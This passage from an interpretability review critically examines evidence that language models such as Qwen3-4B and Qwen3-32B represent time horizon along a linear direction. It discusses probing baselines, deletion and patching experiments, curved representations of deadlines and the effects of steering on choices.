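One would expect this asymmetry if short-term and long-term answers differ in two ways when they are explicit but in only one when they are implicit. Suppose the means of the explicit short-term and long-term answers differ by 3 on a time-word coordinate and by 1 on a style coordinate, while the means of the implicit ones differ only by 1 on the style coordinate. Suppose also that each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. A difference-in-means probe from the explicit answers has the direction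 (3, 1). It classifies explicit answers almost perfectly but only 74% of implicit answers correctly, because it gives most of its weight to the time-word coordinate, which contains only noise in the implicit answers. A probe from the implicit answers has the direction (0, 1) and classifies 98% of both sets correctly.

These invented numbers roughly reproduce all four cells of the table without any coordinate for time horizon. Relabelling the style coordinate "time horizon" would not change the accuracies. We therefore cannot tell from the published accuracies whether the probes detect style or time horizon.

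It is also unclear whether the asymmetry is real, because each row of the table comes from a different model. Training on implicit answers in Qwen3-32B, or on explicit ones in Qwen3-4B, would give two rows for the same model.

### Wording baselines

The most useful missing number is the accuracy of a classifier that doesn't use the model, such as a bag-of-words classifier, which fits a logistic regression to how often each word occurs in an answer and ignores word order. If it reached 95% on the 60 held-out implicit pairs, the probe's 99.2% would be an advantage of about five answers, too few to show that the model contributes anything beyond vocabulary. If it reached 60%, the probe would be detecting something that word counts don't capture.

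Neither study reports such a baseline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report the shuffled-label control, and Mráz and Shenk report neither check for their probes.

Word counts treat "redesigning" and "rebuilding" as unrelated. A stricter baseline would average the vectors that the model assigns to an answer's words before its first layer, where similar words already have similar vectors. This would be a particularly fair test for Mráz and Shenk, who also average over the answer's tokens. A bag-of-words classifier trained on explicit answers would probably do poorly on implicit ones, which lack the time words it relied on. If averaged word vectors also stayed well below 77% on this transfer, the transfer result would become the best evidence in either study that the probes detect more than vocabulary.

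The split between training and test questions could be stricter too. With a random split, nearly all of the implicit set's ten contrasts, such as consume versus invest, will appear in both the training and test sets, so a probe can learn the typical vocabulary of "invest" answers in training and use it to classify the test answers. Researchers could train on nine contrasts, test on the tenth, and repeat this for each contrast.

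Researchers could test whether the direction reflects abstraction by training a probe on abstract and concrete sentences unrelated to time, then applying it to the short-term and long-term answers. Near-chance accuracy would be evidence against this explanation. Accuracy of 90% would make "long-term" a doubtful name for the direction, because it might represent abstraction instead.

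## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even if better examples removed the confound with abstraction and a probe detected only time horizon, the model might still not use that information when it answers. Mechanistic Validity's *E02 — Linear Probe*, part of an online framework for checking interpretability claims, treats a probe's accuracy as an upper limit on what a model could extract linearly.

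A model can also encode the same information twice and use only one copy. Suppose two coordinates of an activation both encode a date, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The model computes its answer from the second alone. The best linear probe weights the coordinates in inverse proportion to their noise variance, 25 to 1, so it reads almost entirely from the first. Deleting the probe's direction from the activation would change the model's answer by only about 4%.

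Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, give a general version of this argument. The probe's best direction is

u(probe) ∝ Σ⁻¹c

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c records how each coordinate varies with the quantity being read. This is the same whitening that Mráz and Shenk apply to their difference in means. The direction whose deletion most changes the output is, to a first approximation, the leading eigenvector of

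G = E[g·gᵀ]

where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. So the probe's direction depends on how the data vary, and the other depends on what the later layers respond to.

Fadnavis and colleagues add that networks have no structural reason to align the two directions. This claim is too strong, because training favors networks that respond to information available in a clean form. The algebra shows that the directions can differ, but only an experiment can show whether they do in a given model.

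### Deleting calendar dates

Fadnavis and colleagues ran such an experiment on questions like "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" (the answer is 99). Their main model was Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per activation. It answers 42% of the questions correctly.

Their probe predicts a day's position on a circle, with day n of the year encoded as sin(2πn/365) and cos(2πn/365) so that 31 December is next to 1 January. The probe is a linear regression fitted to activations from 3,650 prompts, ten for each day of the year. At layer 1 it explains about 98% of the variance in the sine and cosine values.

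They then deleted the probe's directions while the model answered duration questions:

x → x − UᵀUx

The rows of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span whatever is to be deleted. Without the probe's directions, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. Deleting four random directions cost 0.04 points on average. But when they deleted four directions that they had found by searching for damaging ones, accuracy fell to zero. Three other models gave similar results for the searched directions:

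| Model | Layer | Accuracy before | Four searched directions deleted | Four random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0 | 44% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 42% | 0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 51% | 0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 51% | 6% | 51.0% |

They also tried two other tasks on Gemma 2 2B, each with few prompts. On 25 single-digit sums, deleting the searched directions cut accuracy from 100% to 32%, while deleting the direction of a perfect probe changed nothing. On 60 questions about moving along a number line, accuracy was 20% before any deletion. Deleting the searched directions cut it to zero, while deleting the probe's directions instead raised it by 6 points.

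Perhaps their most useful control is an untrained network. The date probe explained 95.6% of the variance even in Pythia 1.4B with its initial random weights. Random weights still give different words different activations, and a regression can exploit those differences. The same control would be useful for time-horizon probes. If a probe on a randomly initialised Qwen3-4B sorted 80% of the answers correctly, only accuracy above 80% on the trained model could count as evidence of anything the model had learned.

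### How the search finds its directions

Fadnavis and colleagues call their search distributed alignment search. For a chosen layer and number of directions k, it works as follows:

1. Fill a matrix with random numbers and convert its first k rows into perpendicular unit vectors. These form U.
2. Run the model on eight duration questions, deleting the directions in U at the chosen layer.
3. Compute the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
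4. Adjust the matrix so that the loss gets larger, leaving the model's own weights alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 400 adjustments. Do this from five random starts and keep the most damaging result.

The paper describes the fourth step in one place as minimising the loss and in another as maximising the damage. It must be maximising the damage, because the final losses in the paper are negative (−105 for k = 4). Since −log p can't be negative, the program evidently minimised the loss with its sign reversed.

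Standard distributed alignment search swaps values instead of deleting them. Mechanistic Validity's *E01 — Distributed Alignment Search & IIA* describes copying the values in a subspace from the run on one input into the run on another, then checking whether the output changes as predicted. For example, inserting values from "April 15th and June 22nd" into the run on the question above should change the answer from 99 to 68 if the subspace holds the start date. The search looks for the subspace in which such swaps succeed most often.

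A model that answers 68 after a swap has evidently processed the new date. After a deletion, a model that fails to answer correctly may have lost the date or something else it needed to answer the question.

### What an angle of 88 degrees means

To compare the probe's subspace with the searched one, Fadnavis and colleagues measure the angle between them. Two lines form one angle, but two k-dimensional subspaces form k principal angles. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of vectors, one from each subspace. One then looks for the closest pair perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on. The cosines of these angles are the singular values σ(i) of U(probe)·U(search)ᵀ, and the "readout–mediator angle" is the average:

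θ = (1/k)·Σ arccos σ(i)

An angle of 0° would mean that the subspaces coincide, and 90° that they are entirely perpendicular.

The measured angles were 88.3° and 87.9°, about what chance produces. In a space with d dimensions, two random k-dimensional subspaces form an average angle of about arccos √(k/d). For d = 2,304, that is 88.3° when k = 2 and 87.6° when k = 4.

So the probe's directions are no closer to the damaging directions than random ones would be. Nearly all pairs of small subspaces in such a large space are almost perpendicular, so this comparison does not show that the model keeps the two sets of directions separate.

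A chance-level angle does not show that a subspace is unused, either. Fadnavis and colleagues also deleted the four directions along which the activations vary most. These lie at 86.7° to the searched directions, about one degree from the chance value, but deleting them lowered accuracy by 18.5 points.

### What the deletion may have broken

Several measurements by Fadnavis and colleagues cast doubt on their interpretation that the model computes durations in the subspace spanned by the four searched directions.

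The searched directions account for about 19% of an activation's length, compared with 4% for four random directions and 3% for the probe's, so part of the difference in accuracy may reflect how much of the activation each deletion removes. The 18.5-point loss from deleting the highest-variance directions, which were not chosen for their effect on dates, also suggests this. A fairer control would scale up the random deletions to remove 19%.

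After the deletion, none of the model's answers began with an integer. A model that had lost only the date information would presumably still guess a number of days. The loss also rose by about 69. A model that assigned equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary would have a loss of only 12.5, so the deletion made the correct answer far less likely than blind guessing would.

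However, the deletion did not break the model in general. Accuracy stayed at 100% on 80 simple sums and 80 counting questions, though it fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on questions about how many items remain after some are removed. The directions evidently matter for duration questions in particular, but they might encode the form of the question rather than the dates. They are most active on the space after a month's name and on the final "is", and less active on the month names themselves. When Fadnavis and colleagues made the same deletion for duration questions with different wording, accuracy fell by 9 points, compared with 36 on the original wording.

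The probe result has a problem too. According to the appendix, the deletion applies at "the pre-token position", apparently the last position before the answer, but the dates appear earlier in the question. If the deletion didn't change those earlier tokens, later layers could still read the dates from them. Deleting the date directions from the last token would then have little effect, even if the model relied on those directions elsewhere.

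The calendar study therefore gives stronger support for testing whether a model uses a direction than for its own account of how Gemma 2 counts days. It also examines dates and durations in prompts, so it cannot show whether Qwen3-4B uses its time-horizon direction.

### Patching and attribution in Qwen3-4B

Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that change its choices, without first assuming a direction. Each of the model's 36 layers has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which makes 72 candidates.

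Their most direct method was activation patching. Suppose two investment prompts differ only in their deadline, 8 months in the first and 10 years in the second, and the model picks the early payout in the first and the late one in the second. The researchers run both prompts and save every block's output. They then rerun the first prompt, but replace the output of one block, such as attention at layer 24, with that block's saved output from the second. If the model now leans towards the late payout, that block's output affects the choice.

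Researchers can patch in either direction. In "noising", they put the second prompt's output into the first run to test whether the model needed the original output to reach its answer. In "denoising", they put the first prompt's output into the second run to test whether that output alone is enough to restore the first answer.

In 71 pairs of investment prompts, the attention blocks at layers 24 and 21 and the feed-forward blocks at layers 35 and 31 stood out. The layer 24 block was the only attention block that scored above 0.5 on the measure of disruption from noising.

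Patching needs a new run for every block and every pair, so they also used a cheaper approximation. If a is a block's output on one prompt and b its output on the other, the effect of replacing a with b is roughly

effect ≈ (b − a)·∂m/∂a

where m is the difference in the model's scores for the two options. One backward pass gives this gradient for every block at once. The estimate fails when the model is almost certain of its answer, because a tiny change then has no effect even if a full replacement would reverse the choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore used a variant, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs.

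On the A/B pairs, this method gave a sharp peak at layer 24 and a smaller one at layers 31 to 35. Rios-Sialer and colleagues count four methods that agree on layers 17 to 35: probing, patching on the investment prompts, and attribution on both kinds of prompt. They take this agreement as strong evidence of a real structure for time preference.

### How much the agreement is worth

Agreement on layers 17 to 35 is not very informative, because that range covers 19 of the 36 layers. Four blocks picked at random from the 72 would all fall within it about 7% of the time. The range also includes the end of the network, where blocks can easily affect any answer. For example, the output of the feed-forward block at layer 35 goes almost directly into the scores for the next token.

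The agreement on attention at layer 24 is much more specific. This block ranks highest of the 36 attention blocks in three searches: patching on investment prompts, attribution on A/B pairs, and a further patching run on goals. Three random rankings would agree on their top block only once in 1,296 tries, so this block very probably does something important in these tasks.

However, the four methods are not fully independent. Attribution approximates patching, so the two should agree on the same kind of prompt. Probing measures something else, and a concept that becomes readable at one layer often remains readable through the last layer. The time-horizon probe had already passed 95% accuracy at around layer 17, seven layers before the attention block that matters most, so that block can hardly be what makes the answers easy to classify.

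The calendar study shows why agreement between methods should be compared with chance. Fadnavis and colleagues write that attribution converges on the same attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) as their own search for heads with calendar-like patterns, but the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.035. The top 24 heads in each ranking had 6 in common, where chance would give about 3.

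Fadnavis and colleagues' methods also located the computation in different layers. Attribution peaked at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, near the end of the network, while the deletion that did severe damage was at layer 1. They explain that an early deletion removes information that all the later layers depend on. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that a computation's "location" can refer to where information enters, where the model transforms it or where it affects the answer.

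Even if layer 24 is special, its role may not be specific to time. All of these tasks ask the model to choose between two answers, which requires attention to move information about the options to the end of the prompt. A block that does this for every two-way choice would rank highest whether the question concerned deadlines or city sizes. Varying the labels and the order of the options, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did in one search, rules out a preference for the letter A but not this explanation. Patching the same blocks on choices unrelated to time would test it.

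The run on 160 pairs of goals, which the model labels short-term or long-term, gives some evidence on this point. Attention at layers 24 and 21 again had large effects, but the important feed-forward blocks were at layers 8 to 11, 18 and 27 instead of layers 31 and 35.

The early cluster makes sense if the model has to work out how long a goal takes, since the investment prompts already state their delays. The absence of layers 31 and 35 is harder to reconcile with a single location for time. It suggests that those blocks handle something specific to the investment and A/B prompts, such as comparing payouts or choosing an option label. The two attention blocks are more likely to handle something both tasks share, but that could be either time or the choice between two answers.

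A more precise test blocks attention between particular tokens. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) does this for questions whose answer depends on a date. Predictions got worse when the tokens naming the subject could not attend to the date in earlier layers, and when the final token could not attend to it in later layers. The date therefore reaches the answer both through the subject and directly. The paper cautions that these two routes are not separate sets of components. Likewise, layers 17 to 35 of Qwen3-4B can pass on information about time without being dedicated to it.

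### Another variable in the same layers

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found direct evidence that these layers hold information about more than time preference. They probed them for an unrelated variable, the reliability of a chain of reasoning as its steps accumulate, using activations at the tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. The probe decoded reliability with about 95% accuracy from layer 19 to layer 31.

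This removes much of the probing support for the localisation claim. If reliability is also easy to read from layers 19 to 31, then being able to read time horizon there does not show that those layers are specialised for time. The model may hold many kinds of processed information about a prompt in them. A survey of twenty unrelated concepts would show whether time horizon is unusual, and by how much.

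The finding is less of a problem for the patching results. A probe for reliability shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that attention at layer 24 affects judgements of reliability. Testing that would require patching pairs of prompts, one with a sound chain of reasoning and the other with an unsound one.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also report that the direction for reliability is orthogonal to the one for time preference. This offers some reassurance that the time probe isn't detecting reliability instead. It isn't evidence that the model has a dedicated channel for each, because about 95% of random pairs of directions in a 2,560-dimensional space are within 2.2 degrees of perpendicular.

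### From a component to a direction

Patching can show that a component affects the model's answer, but not that the effect comes from the direction the probe reads. When researchers patch attention at layer 24, they replace its whole output, which may include information about the deadline, the delays, the comparison between payouts and the label of the preferred option. Any of these could cause the change in the answer, even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction.

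Steering does act on a single direction, but it tests whether adding that direction is sufficient to change behaviour, not whether the behaviour depends on it, as the blog post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* points out.

Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by patching only along the direction. With a and b again as the block's outputs on the two prompts, and d as the time-horizon direction scaled to length 1, the replacement would be

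a → a + ((b − a)·d)·d

This gives the first run the second prompt's value along d and leaves the rest of the block's output unchanged. The complementary test replaces everything except the value along d. Both tests need controls with random directions, scaled to change the activation by the same amount, to avoid the mismatch in the calendar study.

Suppose replacing the block's whole output moves the model 60% of the way to the other answer. If patching only along d moves it 50% of the way and the complementary patch moves it 10%, most of the block's effect comes from the component along d. If those two figures are reversed, the model's choice depends mainly on something else in the block's output, no matter how accurately the probe classifies the text.

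## Whether one direction can hold a scale from seconds to centuries

Patching or steering along a time-horizon direction assumes that there is a single direction to use. Fitting a direction to short-term and long-term examples always produces one, whatever shape the model's representation has. The difference between the two groups' average activations is a single vector, and logistic regression with two labels gives a single set of weights.

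Researchers have to vary time in more steps to learn anything about shape. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) does this with a timer variable in four models. The averages for three timer values can span at most two dimensions, so the paper repeats its analysis with up to 51 values and counts the dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variation among the averages.

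| Timer values | Most dimensions possible | Dimensions needed (mean of four models) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 11 | 10 | 3.25 |
| 21 | 20 | 3.48 |
| 51 | 50 | 3.98 |

A timer with 51 values therefore needs about four dimensions, which is more than a line has but far fewer than 51 values could have used. A study with only two values could have found only one dimension.

### Sixteen deadlines in Qwen3-4B

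Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on time horizon. Their investment prompts use 16 deadlines: 1 second, 1 hour, 1 day or 1 week; 1, 2 or 6 months; 1, 3 or 5 years; 1, 3 or 5 decades; and 1, 2 or 5 centuries. They recorded activations at 15 of the model's 36 layers and at 16 kinds of position in the prompt, then applied principal component analysis (PCA) separately to each combination of layer and position.

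PCA subtracts the average activation and finds the first principal component, the unit vector u for which the projection u·x varies most across the data. The second component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. At layer 24, at the end of the user's message, the first component accounted for 44% of the variance and the second for 30%. At layer 31, just before the reply, they accounted for 71% and 16%.

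The points clustered by deadline, in order from seconds to centuries, along a curve. The clusters became easier to tell apart between layer 3 and layer 24. This result looks much stronger than the one for the implicit answers, which PCA could not separate, but the investment prompts differ almost only in the deadline, the sums and the delays, so the components have little else to capture. The large percentages therefore don't show that time horizon is prominent when the model reads ordinary text.

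The order of the clusters is also weaker evidence than it seems. The 16 deadlines use eight unit words, and any deadline with a larger unit is longer than any with a smaller one. Six months, for example, is less than a year. A model that represented only the unit words, in their usual order, would therefore get most of the sequence right without combining the number with the unit. Adding "100 years" and "36 months" to the list would test this. If the model represents duration, "100 years" should lie near "1 century" and not near "5 years".

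Rios-Sialer and colleagues call their plots of the curve descriptive, report no formal test of how well the clusters separate, and warn that a two-dimensional plot of a 2,560-dimensional space can distort it. The warning is partly unnecessary, because a linear projection keeps straight lines straight. If the cluster averages clearly bend in the plot, they don't lie on a straight line in the full space either.

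The meaning of the bend is less certain. Horizon itself may follow a curve, or it may run straight along one axis while something else, perhaps the model's certainty, varies along a second. In a separate test, the model reliably took the early payout for deadlines under six months and the late payout for deadlines of ten years or more, but for deadlines of one to five years its choice depended almost entirely on which option was listed first. If certainty is high at both ends and low in the middle, plotting it against horizon gives an arch. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing prompts with the same deadline but different degrees of certainty.

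### Does the direction reverse within the prompt?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also report that the direction encoding the horizon is unstable within the prompt. Short deadlines have strongly negative values on the first component at the end of the section that tells the model to choose, but positive values at the end of the next section, which specifies the reply format. If that reversal is real, a vector that means "long-term" at one token could mean "short-term" a few tokens later, which would be a problem for anyone who adds the same vector at every token.

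However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because u and −u capture the same variance and the software may return either. The researchers fitted PCA separately at each position. In the plots that follow one position through the layers, they matched signs between neighbouring layers, but the overall sign of each plot is still arbitrary. A reversal between two such plots may therefore reflect only the choice of sign.

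The better evidence is a plot of values at layer 24 across the prompt. Even with signs matched between neighbouring positions, the values swing widely until the end of the user's message. But the first component might track the deadline at one token and the sum of money at another. A more direct test would subtract the average activation for seconds from the average for centuries at one position, then use the resulting vector to rank the deadlines at a second position. If the deadlines came out in reverse order, the reversal would be genuine.

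### From a deadline to a choice

In Qwen's chat format, four tokens separate the user's message from the model's reply: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens a new turn, and the word "assistant". Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the model converts a graded time horizon into a two-way choice at these four tokens.

At the end-of-turn marker, the deadlines are cleanly ordered, but prompts where the model will choose the early payout overlap heavily with those where it will choose the late one. The two groups separate over the next tokens and no longer overlap by the "assistant" token. Prompts without a deadline start away from the curve and join it over the same tokens. The researchers attribute the change to attention, mainly in layers 18 to 24, which include the blocks that mattered most in their patching experiments.

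The plots show that the upcoming choice becomes one of the largest sources of variation by the end of this stretch, but it may have been present earlier. PCA displays only the directions with the most variance, and it did not show the contrast in the implicit answers that a probe detected almost perfectly. A probe trained at the end-of-turn marker might predict the eventual choice even though the plot shows only overlap there.

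The early layers are harder to explain with this account. The two groups are already separated in the early layers at "assistant", and even at layer 0 at the line break that follows it. Attention at layer 0 draws on the earlier tokens before any layer has processed them, so the separation there can't come from a conversion at higher layers over the preceding tokens. It more probably reflects words in the prompt that predict the choice, such as "week" or "centuries".

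Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that, at the line break after the end-of-turn marker, the attention blocks' outputs zigzag from layer to layer while the residual stream changes smoothly. They interpret the zigzag as active reorganisation. A simpler explanation is that the residual stream is a running total, so neighbouring layers share most of their content, whereas each attention block produces a new output. The outputs should therefore be more irregular than the running total even without any reorganisation.

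### Splitting a curve with a straight line

Suppose the representation really is curved. A linear probe can still classify perfectly, and a simple example shows why that is poor evidence that a straight push will work. Place five horizons on a half-circle of radius 10:

- a day at (−10, 0)
- a month at (−7.1, 7.1)
- a year at (0, 10)
- a decade at (7.1, 7.1)
- a century at (10, 0)

If the day and the month are labeled short-term and the decade and the century long-term, the two groups average (−8.5, 3.5) and (8.5, 3.5), so the difference in means is horizontal. The sign of the first coordinate classifies all four labeled points correctly, and its value puts all five points in order. A linear regression on these points would explain 98% of the variance in their rank. These results don't show that the points lie on a curve.

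Now steer by moving a point to the right.

| Start | Step to the right | New point | Distance from the half-circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 | (1, 10) | 0.05 |
| Year | 10 | (10, 10) | 4.1 |
| Month | 7.1 | (0, 7.1) | 2.9 |
| Century | 1 | (11, 0) | 1.0 |

A small step from the year stays close to the curve, because the curve is horizontal there. A step of 10 reaches a point with the same probe score as the century, but the century is still 10 units away and the nearest point on the curve is the decade. The curve is vertical at the century, so even a small step from there moves straight off it. The same vector can therefore approximate movement along the curve well for some prompts and badly for others. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe their steering vector as a first-order approximation to this movement, and other researchers have built steering methods that follow curves.

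The range of the training examples matters too. A direction fitted only to the day and the month would give the five horizons scores of −3.8, 3.8, 9.2, 9.2 and 3.8, so a century would score the same as a month. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a similar failure with dated texts. An axis drawn through a few known dates ordered the dates between them well, but later dates did not fall on a straight extension of an axis built from earlier dates, and earlier dates did not fall on one built from later dates. Training pairs that contrast "this quarter" with "20 years" likewise give little reason to trust the resulting direction for seconds or centuries.

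*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a test that would also suit time horizons. It takes the average activation for each year from 1990 to 2024, in five languages and three date formats, and checks whether the vectors from each year's average to the next point the same way. If the averages lay on a straight line, all the vectors would point the same way. On the half-circle above, each vector is turned 45 degrees from the one before, so the first and last are 135 degrees apart.

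### Lines, circles and curves for other kinds of time

Research on how models represent dates began with linear methods. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used linear regression probes to recover dates and locations from a model's activations, which made it plausible that a model has something like a timeline. But as the half-circle shows, a linear probe can fit well even when the representation is substantially curved.

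In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) later searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into a large set of simpler features, and found that days of the week and months of the year form circles. A single direction can't represent the circle of weekdays, because a line from Monday to Sunday puts those two consecutive days at opposite ends. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for sums such as adding a number of days to a weekday. This is stronger evidence than exists for the curve of deadlines, which researchers have so far seen only in plots.

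Even the weekday circle is in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines it at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 6,720 sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" that vary the balance between two days over five levels. A sentence split evenly between Monday and Wednesday might land near Tuesday if the circle is a continuous scale, but should combine the Monday and Wednesday spokes without resembling Tuesday if the days are separate spokes. The same experiment would work for deadlines. An activation for "either a week or a decade" should resemble one for "a year" only if positions between the model's clusters are meaningful.

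Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, offer a way to choose between such shapes. Multidimensional scaling arranges items so that the distances between them match a given set of distances. In the supervised version, the researcher proposes a shape, such as a line or a circle, and measures how well the activations reproduce the distances it implies. On temporal reasoning tasks, the best shape varied by feature and included circles, lines and clusters. The shapes were stable across model families and sizes but changed with the context, which makes it less surprising that deadlines might look different at different points in a prompt. Applying the method to the 16 deadlines would test whether a curve fits them better than other shapes, instead of judging the curve by eye.

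Studies of historical time usually find that models represent dates along an open curve. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found that for the years 1900 to 1999, distance along the curve roughly tracks the number of years between two dates, although recent years are spread further apart. Straight-line distance is a reliable guide to the time between dates only for nearby points.

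*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), explains where these shapes come from. If two time words occur together at a rate that depends mainly on the interval between the times they name, then training on those statistics produces circles for cyclic time and open curves for historical time. They prove this for simple word-embedding models and find the same shapes in larger language models. By the same reasoning, a model would probably arrange "week", "year" and "century" along a curve simply because of how people use these words. The curve in Qwen3-4B would then be evidence about how the model represents time words, and showing that the model uses the curve to make decisions would take a separate experiment.

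### Logarithmic compression

Five centuries is about 16 billion times as long as one second. On a linear scale one metre long, a year would be 2 millimetres from the short end and a month less than 0.2, so all the shorter deadlines would be almost in the same place. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, a day would be at 48 centimetres and a year at 74. The separate clusters in Qwen3-4B therefore suggest some kind of compression, though a model that only distinguished the unit words would also produce separate clusters.

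In *The Other Mind* (2025), Li and colleagues measured compression directly by asking language models to judge how similar pairs of years are. The larger models behaved as if they had a reference year, and the perceived distance of other years from it grew roughly with the logarithm of the actual distance. Psychologists call this pattern in people the Weber–Fechner law. Li and colleagues also found neurons whose activation correlated with the same logarithmic distance.

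*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the distances between activations with those that a logarithmic scale predicts, at 16 layers in each of two models and in three domains, including time. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.96 across all 96 combinations, and a linear scale never fitted better. Yet both models performed at chance when asked to distinguish between durations or other temporal magnitudes, so an orderly internal scale does not guarantee that a model can use it. Qwen3-4B may have the same problem with deadlines of one to five years, where it relies on option order.

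Compression affects where a two-class probe's boundary falls, though it does not imply impatience. Suppose every short-term example is about three months away and every long-term one is 20 years away. The midpoint is about 10 years on a linear scale and 2.2 years on a logarithmic one, so a five-year plan would count as short-term on the linear scale and long-term on the logarithmic one. Mráz and Shenk, or anyone else with a probe trained on explicit answers, could check how it classifies such plans in minutes, provided that the new examples differed only in the stated duration.

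### A local approximation or a product of two labels

Mráz and Shenk write that their experiments suggest time horizon can be represented by simple linear directions in Qwen3. This is plausible over a limited range, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Most practical questions about short-term and long-term advice concern weeks to decades, a narrower range than seconds to centuries. If the training examples cover that narrower range, a linear direction may order new examples correctly and support moderate steering.

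The single direction may instead come from the labels. Researchers sorted the answers into two groups and computed the vector between them. The probe's accuracy doesn't show that an answer about ten years scores higher than one about two years.

Knowing how the short-term/long-term direction relates to the curve of deadlines would help decide between these readings. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat the direction as an approximation to the curve, but their evidence is indirect. They built the steering vector from implicit answers, which mention no durations, and found the curve in prompts about money with stated deadlines. They note that PCA misses the implicit direction and consider this consistent with a curved representation, but it is equally consistent with the direction and the curve being unrelated.

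One of their patching results hints that the model handles prompts with and without deadlines differently. In 57 pairs of prompts where both had a deadline, patching feed-forward blocks made the model much less certain of its next token, as if it were choosing among about four equally likely ones. In 10 pairs where neither had a deadline, the equivalent number was about 1.4. The researchers conclude that these blocks process the deadline and do not encode the preference itself. Ten pairs are very few, but if the conclusion is right, a direction learned from texts without deadlines might miss much of what the model does when it reads a deadline.

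Testing whether the steering vector approximates a time scale requires projecting the averages for the 16 deadlines onto it at the same layer and token position. Projections that ran in order from seconds to centuries would be good evidence that it does. If they were in no particular order, the vector would more likely reflect the strategic tone of the implicit answers.

### Comparisons with dates and durations

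None of the studies discussed here compares the short-term/long-term direction with directions for calendar dates or durations in the same model. The calendar-date deletion experiment used Gemma 2 2B and different questions, so its vectors cannot be compared with those from Qwen.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared the time-horizon direction with the direction for reasoning reliability, and their results show how such measurements can mislead. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, yet the time-horizon probe, applied unchanged to the reasoning chains, sorted reliable from unreliable ones with 73% accuracy at layer 10 and 63% at layer 24. The researchers infer that the two variables overlap on a curved surface but share no linear direction.

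A probe can partly sort another probe's data even when the two are perpendicular and the representation isn't curved. Suppose reliable and unreliable chains differ on average by (0.5, 1) in two coordinates, which each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The best linear probe for reliability is then proportional to (0, 1), because the correlation predicts the difference in the first coordinate from the difference in the second. A time-horizon probe with weights (1, 0) is perpendicular to it, but can still tell reliable from unreliable chains with about 60% accuracy because they differ by 0.5 along the first coordinate. A comparison with dates or durations should therefore report both the angle between the probes and how well each works on the other's data.

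Such a comparison would be especially informative for years, because the distance from a reference year that Li and colleagues describe is close to a time horizon. The year 2050 is long-term only relative to the present. If a model has a general scale for how far off something is, the short-term/long-term direction should order future years by their distance from now. It might even give a high score to a distant past year such as 1950. A direction that separated "firefighting" from "culture-building" but ordered neither years nor stated durations would be hard to call a scale of time.

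## Steering choices along the direction

Both studies of time horizon report that adding a direction to the residual stream changes what the model chooses. A direction can control choices in this way even if it isn't a true scale of time.

### From a vector to a choice

Mráz and Shenk divide their difference-in-means direction by its own length, which gives a vector d̂ of length 1. They then change the residual stream at one layer ℓ:

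h(ℓ) → h(ℓ) + α·d̂(ℓ)

Because d̂ has length 1, the magnitude of the steering strength α equals the length of the added vector, αd̂. The experiments use a separate d̂ fitted at each of seven layers and 15 strengths from −128 to +128. The vector is added at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generates. Each token's activation is steered only once, but later tokens attend to earlier ones, so the effect can build up over an answer.

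The prompt gives a question, then both options in random order, then "Answer:", so the model now has to choose between them. The questions are the same explicit and implicit ones used to test the probes.

There are two scores. For the first, the model writes an answer, and a program sorts it into long-term or short-term. For the second, the researchers compare how probable the model finds the text of each option:

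margin = L(long) − L(short)

L(c) = (1/n)·Σ log P(token t of c | the prompt and the earlier tokens of c)

Here n is the number of tokens in option c. Dividing by n stops longer options from scoring worse merely because they have more tokens. The margin can show an effect of steering that is too weak to change any choice.

### Choices in Qwen3-32B

Steering had its largest effect on choices at layer 44. Without steering, the model chose the long-term option on 76.8% of the explicit test questions. At a strength of −128 the share fell to 33.7%, and at +128 it rose to 93.1%.

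Steering towards the short term had a larger effect than steering towards the long term, but the difference is smaller in odds than in percentage points. The long-term share fell by 43 points in one case and rose by only 16 in the other, partly because it had little room to rise. The odds in favour of the long term were 3.3 to 1 without steering. Steering towards the short term lowered them to 0.5 to 1, a factor of 6.5, and steering towards the long term raised them to 13.5 to 1, a factor of 4.1.

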